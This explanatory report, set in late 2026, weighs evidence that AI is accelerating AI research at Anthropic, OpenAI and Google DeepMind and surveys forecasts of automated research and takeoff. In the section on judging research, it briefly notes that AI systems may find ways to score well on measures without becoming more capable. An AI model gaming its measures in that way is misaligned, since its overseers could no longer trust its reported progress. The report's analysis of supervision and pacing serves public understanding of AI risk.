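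METR based its judgement on the index and on other evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for later models. METR said this left the public relying on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

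METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's statement about itself, because METR chose the methods and saw data beyond the company's press releases. But readers who have only the public graph have good reason to believe that progress sped up, and much less reason to conclude that it sped up by a factor of 2.

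### What else changed at Anthropic

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher said colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code, but now try many more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

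METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but a laboratory can also speed up by moving chips from other work to experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

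New training methods are a more serious alternative explanation. In a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024 happened at OpenAI, which moved ahead of its competitors and so set the overall trend. Anthropic's models began improving faster about a year later, also by a factor of about two. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the most capable models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did.

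This explanation fits the public data well and requires fewer assumptions than METR's. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. But the public scores since the break look roughly like a straight line. For METR to be right, AI's contribution must have grown as the other causes faded, with little visible change in the overall pace. That is possible, especially with so few models to plot, but nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require such a coincidence. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

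Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break. If reasoning training explains the break, it must have become important only once Anthropic used much more of it, and outsiders have no record of how much the company used or when.

Better data could also speed up progress without any help from AI. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models used far less compute than the leading ones. The result also doesn't separate human from AI effort, since laboratories increasingly use models to filter and write the data.

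Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so measuring from that period makes the later rise look steeper. Totals for the whole industry can also be misleading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But throughout that time, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the combined revenue.

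### The threshold in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation could plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

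METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before AI could automate research completely.

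By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks it already has. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. METR's baseline includes Anthropic's slow period, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double. And if AI caused only 80 per cent of a twofold speedup, its contribution was less than twofold, although the policy requires only that automation be a plausible explanation.

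### From doubled progress to a tenfold worker speedup

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Training compute is growing no faster than before, so she reasons that software has to supply the whole acceleration. She estimates that software progress must be about 2.5 times as fast as before if software supplied two thirds of past progress, and about 3 times as fast if it supplied half. With a half share, for example, the overall pace is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 times what it was. Because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3 from there on.

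Researchers also need compute for experiments, and that has not sped up either. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so workers would have to be four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster too, but Anthropic's headcount is not growing faster, so AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the necessary worker speedup is about 10, with wide uncertainty.

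She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would duplicate work and need coordinating. The similar figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff is an average from informal polls in which they voted with emoji on an office messaging service.

One exponent can stand in for all three steps:

progress speedup = (worker speedup)^*x*

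Cotra's figures imply that *x* is about 0.3, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2. If *x* is 0.5 instead, a worker speedup of 4 is enough to produce the same doubling. The table shows the worker speedup that each exponent requires. The first and last rows are the ends of the range that would not have surprised METR. The figure of 1.8 is the speedup due to AI if AI explains 80 per cent of a doubling.

| Progress speedup due to AI | Worker speedup if *x* is 0.3 | Worker speedup if *x* is 0.5 |
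|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 |

A small exponent magnifies any error in the measured pace of progress. That pace could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the inference is compatible with almost any worker speedup that people have proposed.

Kwa works in the opposite direction, from what researchers produce. His estimate of 2.8 for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 starts from an eightfold increase in code per person, with half of a researcher's time going to coding before AI. It would be natural to expect the answer to depend heavily on how easily extra code can replace other research work. In a passage headed "Because 8 ≈ e²", he shows that it hardly does. If *M* is the increase in code, σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and β is the original share of time spent coding, then near σ = 1 the logarithm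 of the worker speedup changes by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, that is, when *M* is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that.

This is because two effects cancel. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI made coding about 23 times faster per hour. They would then spend 17 per cent of their time coding and the rest on other work, and the worker speedup would be 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would move most of their time into coding, so coding would need to be only 4.8 times faster per hour to produce the same amount of code. The worker speedup would then be 2.91.

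Kwa also quotes an exponent of 0.55, under which workers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. That is not far above his own estimate, and AI has improved since the spring. Cotra's figure of 10 is much harder to reconcile with the increase in code. If researchers still produce eight times as much code as before, AI would have to make the other half of their work about 12 times faster to reach her figure. So either AI now helps with far more than coding, or labour counts for more than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

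Anthropic's code output also helps show when AI could have become the main cause. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's method converts these figures to worker speedups of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. With an exponent of 0.55, research would have gone 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast. So AI was probably too weak to double the pace when the break began, which fits METR's view that something else started the break. By the middle of 2026, AI could have accounted for most of a doubling.

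### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report is the main evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to greater compute and organisational investment.

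The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, so AI can contribute a great deal while the pace stays the same. He was also describing recent gains, and the lab may have sped up since it collected the data for its report.

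Google's steady trend is consistent with METR's result for Anthropic, but it is evidence against any explanation that should apply to every developer. Google has strong coding models and a lot of compute. If AI assistance alone were enough to double the pace of progress, Google should have sped up at least somewhat, unless its staff use AI less well or spend more of their time on work that AI can't speed up.

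### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if choosing between two equally likely options.

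Loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Nobody has to judge how hard the questions are, and the measure still works once models can answer most of them. Companies seldom publish it because it shows competitors where they stand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

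OpenAI gave figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found a break in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, it takes less than seven months to match the gains of the previous four years. Under standard scaling laws, one would expect progress to slow, because each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

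A sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean that AI capabilities improved seven times as fast, and the change may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied its accumulated discoveries and compute in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation.

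By a rough calculation, held-back work could explain much of the drop so far, even if OpenAI's researchers never worked any faster. If OpenAI's pretraining stood still for two of the four years before the break, the total fall of 0.088 over those four years took only two years of real progress, at 0.044 a year. A backlog of two more years' progress would then add another 0.088, which is about seven months of decline at the new rate. If this is right, the decline should slow soon. A fall that continued at the new rate well into 2027 would need another cause.

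Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 would hardly appear in a graph of loss.

The reverse has happened in 2026, with a sharp break in OpenAI's loss but not in the Epoch index or another capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the gap: models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks let it write at length before it answers. A model could therefore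 become much better at prediction without gaining as much from its longer reasoning.

Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warns against relying on it alone to set limits, since it doesn't measure the second stage of training. For the same reason, two companies' loss curves can't show which company is progressing faster overall.

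### The rate of discovery

If AI were speeding up research generally, people outside the laboratories should notice more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plots every public record its researchers could find and looks for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the widely used program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of those. Microsoft reported vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, though it credited AI for barely 1 per cent of them. The most serious categories generally grew less, and so did the number of vulnerabilities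 that attackers are known to have used. This suggests that some of the increase is in less important discoveries, although attackers may not use a vulnerability until months or years after it is made public.

In mathematics, monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. The number of papers is a poor measure of their importance, so METR also checked lists of famous unsolved problems. AI had helped solve three of these in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. That assessment is now out of date because, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems the study listed as open.

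Improvements to algorithms are the closest public comparison to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven examples. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, became 13 per cent faster with its 2022 release but less than 1 per cent faster with its 2025 release. In the NanoGPT speedrun, progress had been steady since September 2025 after eight slow months, but AI received credit for only five contributions, though some other contributors may have used AI without saying so.

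METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system could beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible reason is that companies have paid for a great deal of AI work on security, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, while few people have a reason to spend as much on a faster chess program. AI may also be better at finding faults than at finding faster methods.

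Secrecy is another possibility, especially in AI research. A company that finds a cheaper way to train or run a model has good reason not to tell its competitors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made its models generate text over 15 per cent more efficiently, but it didn't have to publish this. Anthropic has limited how much its public models will help with developing leading AI systems. Outsiders may therefore see little change in published algorithms even if laboratories are making discoveries much faster.

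## Current forecasts of when people stop being the main driver

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, several forecasters had brought forward their dates for automated AI research, some by more than a year. Others thought the evidence was too weak to justify doing so. Their dates now range from early 2027 to 2040, partly because they disagree and partly because they use similar words for different events.

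### Four different events

The earliest event is AI writing nearly all of a laboratory's code. Anthropic is already close to this, measured by lines of code. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, sets a harder test in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where a company has an "Automated Coder" once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

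In the next stage, AI leads the research while people supervise. Anthropic said AI led 26 per cent of the company's work this way in August. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

Full automation of research has no agreed definition. On 4 May 2026, in *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a 60 per cent probability that a leading model will be able to train its own successor, with no people involved, by the end of 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead forecast when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

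People could still be the main driver of progress after either event. A model might be able to train its successor unaided, but more slowly than a laboratory of people using AI tools. The AI Futures Project's test compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass it even if people and AI working together still did better than either.

The last event is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which Lifland and colleagues call "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts something similar in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). So does Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

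The table also includes two other views. Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definitions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) but is less confident. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and sceptic, debated the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
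| Clark, May | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Models become creative enough to replace researchers |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR is right about how much AI speeds up Anthropic |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | The recent acceleration is real but noisy |
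| Patel, November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Computers can check most AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Automated research speeds progress up sharply |
| Christiano, November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | Developers do not slow down |
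| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Automated research packs many years of progress into one |
| Erdil, November | Intelligence explosion with fixed compute | 10–20% within three years | Evidence for a strong software feedback loop is weak |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 | As above |

Christiano's one in three is for AI that beats people at almost everything, a later event than the automated research that the AI Futures Project considers likely in 2027. The group's own range for that later event starts at 35 per cent, close to his figure, over a period about six weeks longer.

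Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent is the probability that AI gets better at research and that the feedback then continues for a very long way. Someone who accepted Clark's 60 per cent and gave an explosion a one-in-three chance of following would also arrive at 20 per cent. But Erdil's median of 2040 suggests that he disagrees with the others about more than definitions.

### Extending the time horizon

The simplest forecasting method extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of a research project. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best horizon for 80 per cent success had reached three hours by April. The table projects both figures forward using METR's recent doubling time of four months and its older one of seven months.

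| Length of task | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 50% | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 80% | March 2028 | September 2029 |

METR's data don't show which row corresponds to automated research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would guarantee even automated coding. They add that people disagree about how sharply the trend should curve upwards as models improve, and that the choice of curve can change the date enormously. In the December 2025 version of their model, the Automated Coder arrives in 2042 if the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate.

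The argument for an upward curve is that long projects may be made of short ones. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but companies routinely break a year's work into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others, and the team might make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack the wider context might itself be a two-month task. A reader of Todd's spring essay raised a similar objection from experience, saying that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan a large program over several years.

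In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* said AI was unlikely to reach 80 per cent success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and that full automation before then would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. Even the faster trend in the table reaches that milestone only in March 2028, so those who now expect automated research in 2027 are relying on more than the time horizon.

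### Extending AI's contribution

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI explains about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then forecast in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| What they extend | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
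|---|---|
| Worker speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| AI's research judgement, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speedup from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The worker speedup is the easiest of these to extrapolate. In their August forecast for coding, Lifland and colleagues subtracted 1 from the speedup, because a speedup of 1 means that AI gives no help, and then estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. A rise from 2x to 3x therefore counts as one doubling, as does a rise from 3x to 5x. The result depends on what staff say about their own productivity, which they may overstate.

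The forecast from Anthropic's levels of automation depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and two data points are too few to determine it. A straight line from March's 1 per cent to August's 26 per cent reaches 100 per cent in late November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near the top, would pass 90 per cent in January 2027 and 99 per cent in April.

At 100 per cent on this measure, AI would lead all the work, but people would still supervise it. In August, Anthropic still classed none of its work as fully autonomous, so there is no trend in that category to extrapolate. Forecasting a laboratory without researchers from this measure requires the further assumption that supervision ends soon after AI takes the lead.

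### Simulating the feedback loop

A simulation, unlike the simple extensions, can account for each gain in automation speeding up the next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the best-known forecast of this kind alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because such AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a year or two before it.

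The group's more detailed model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier one, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicts that lower expectation. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

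To account for METR's result, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that reached a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median moved later because the remaining histories had slower growth.

Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but the surviving histories here were very unlikely under the model. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. In a typical surviving history, AI's research judgement already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. By contrast, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

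The dates also depend on where the true speedup falls in METR's range. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80 per cent of that on a log scale, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold (1.3^0.8). Todd wrote in the spring that, with Kokotajlo's median settings, the model would take about two more years to go from a 1.2-fold speedup to takeoff. Counting from November, takeoff would come in late 2028.

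The five dates in the table are not fully independent, because most of the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR's assessment was also the biggest influence on the group's forecast. An error in those inputs would shift several dates together.

### Judging from the research itself

Clark based his 60 per cent estimate mainly on the common trend across many tests of the skills that AI research needs, not on a formula. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real programs, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether it can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21.5 to 95.5 per cent in fifteen months. He concluded that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that most progress comes from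 engineering.

Clark held back from forecasting automated research in 2027 because he thought research also needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. Move 37, a famously original move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016, had no impressive successor after ten years. His reason for caution has weakened since he wrote, because in September OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark expects that this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods that people will have to fix.

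Mathematics also changed Patel's mind. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. His new forecast depends on AI research resembling mathematics, where a computer can check progress. Cindy Wu objected on social media that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because AI systems will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good general measures exist, such as the loss on unseen text, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves, or how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods people invented for one task have often worked for many others, as the Transformer did after its success in translation.

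Patel is right that such measures exist, but the gap that opened in 2026 between OpenAI's loss and broader indexes of capability gives some support to Wu's objection. An automated researcher that worked only to reduce the loss could therefore do so quickly while making much less progress on what people want from AI.

### The sceptics' forecasts

Erdil accepts that AI will keep improving, but he doubts that AI systems with fixed compute and little new data beyond what they generate could improve themselves enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for this is insufficient, which fairly describes the estimates of r and of how far labour can replace compute. His forecasts for 2027 are still ambitious. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

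Ramez Naam, who takes the sceptic's side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), has also supplied evidence against simple extrapolation. He found that time horizons were 33 to 41 times as long on benchmarks as in companies' own work, a gap of a little over five doublings. If the same gap applies to research, the dates in the time-horizon table should be about 20 months later on the faster trend and about three years later on the slower one. The gap could close if companies learn to give agents the context they lack.

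Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, distrusts the mood behind these forecasts. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's laboratories amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. This is a reason to discount the shared alarm of people who work and socialise together, but it applies less to METR's measurements, which anyone can criticise on their merits.

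John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. He said earlier attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

Some people expect research to be automated soon and the rest of the world to change slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that this view explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

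One view is that AI will improve its own software for months while physical technology hardly changes, and that the resulting superintelligence will then make centuries of progress in months or less. Another is that robots and factories will have to join the feedback loop first, so the transformation will take years and people will see signs of it earlier. A third is that there will be no takeoff, and AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down. Cotra links to a 2025 post by the economist Tyler Cowen, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, for the idea that AI might add half a percentage point to economic growth.

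Someone who holds the third view can agree with Clark about 2028 and still expect ordinary life in 2035. Cotra also notes that people who forecast the earliest dates for human-level AI tend to define it less strictly, which makes the gap between that milestone and superintelligence look longer.

### How recent forecasts have scored

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and Todd himself.

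| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
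| AI solves an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Effect on economic output and employment | Small by now (most forecasters) | Small |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to 18 months. His own forecasts for the two tests were much higher than most people's but still far too low. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027.

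Cotra's forecast failed even faster. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she expected more than 100 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so her new forecast may be impossible to check.

This record does not justify moving every current forecast earlier, because some forecasters may already have corrected for their past errors. Todd traces his to two causes. He had forecast a pace halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says he corrected both by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

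Forecasters greatly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but were roughly right about the economy. Much of research judgement resembles neither, so their record is little help in predicting when AI will acquire it.

The AI 2027 scenario, a prominent forecast, has erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also estimated in November that AI's contribution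 to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The same group's dates have moved both later and earlier. The December 2025 model gave later dates, but in the first months of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was more likely than not. Forecasters should revise in response to evidence, but revisions this large mean the next surprise could easily move the date by another year. Mowshowitz argues that people who changed their minds only after METR's report should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

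### Choosing to slow down

The earliest dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing down. Lifland and colleagues state this condition and argue for a pause, because they don't think companies are on course to make such a system safe. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If people act on warnings like these, automated research could arrive later than these dates even though the forecasts were sound.

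A single company can do little alone to slow AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and discoveries from it can still go into the delayed model.

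In his essay, Amodei also proposes what legislation should contain, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A law could bind every American developer at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

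The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the term meant any use of AI to improve AI, the ban would cover the coding tools that every laboratory uses today. If it meant only research without people, a company could comply by keeping a few people in the process, even if they did little more than approve what the AI proposed.

Laboratories could also choose to keep people in charge. OpenAI says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. A company could require people to approve each large experiment even after AI had become better than they were at choosing experiments. That rule would keep research from going faster than people could review it.

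The investment group Macroscopic Ventures asked forecasters from the Swift Centre how likely deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, was to delay AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. They gave a 19 per cent chance of a delay of a year or more, Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, partly because they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

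Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates, which made the median seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes a slowdown is equally likely no matter when the technology arrives, though Oscar expects that governments would be more likely to pass strong laws if they had more time.
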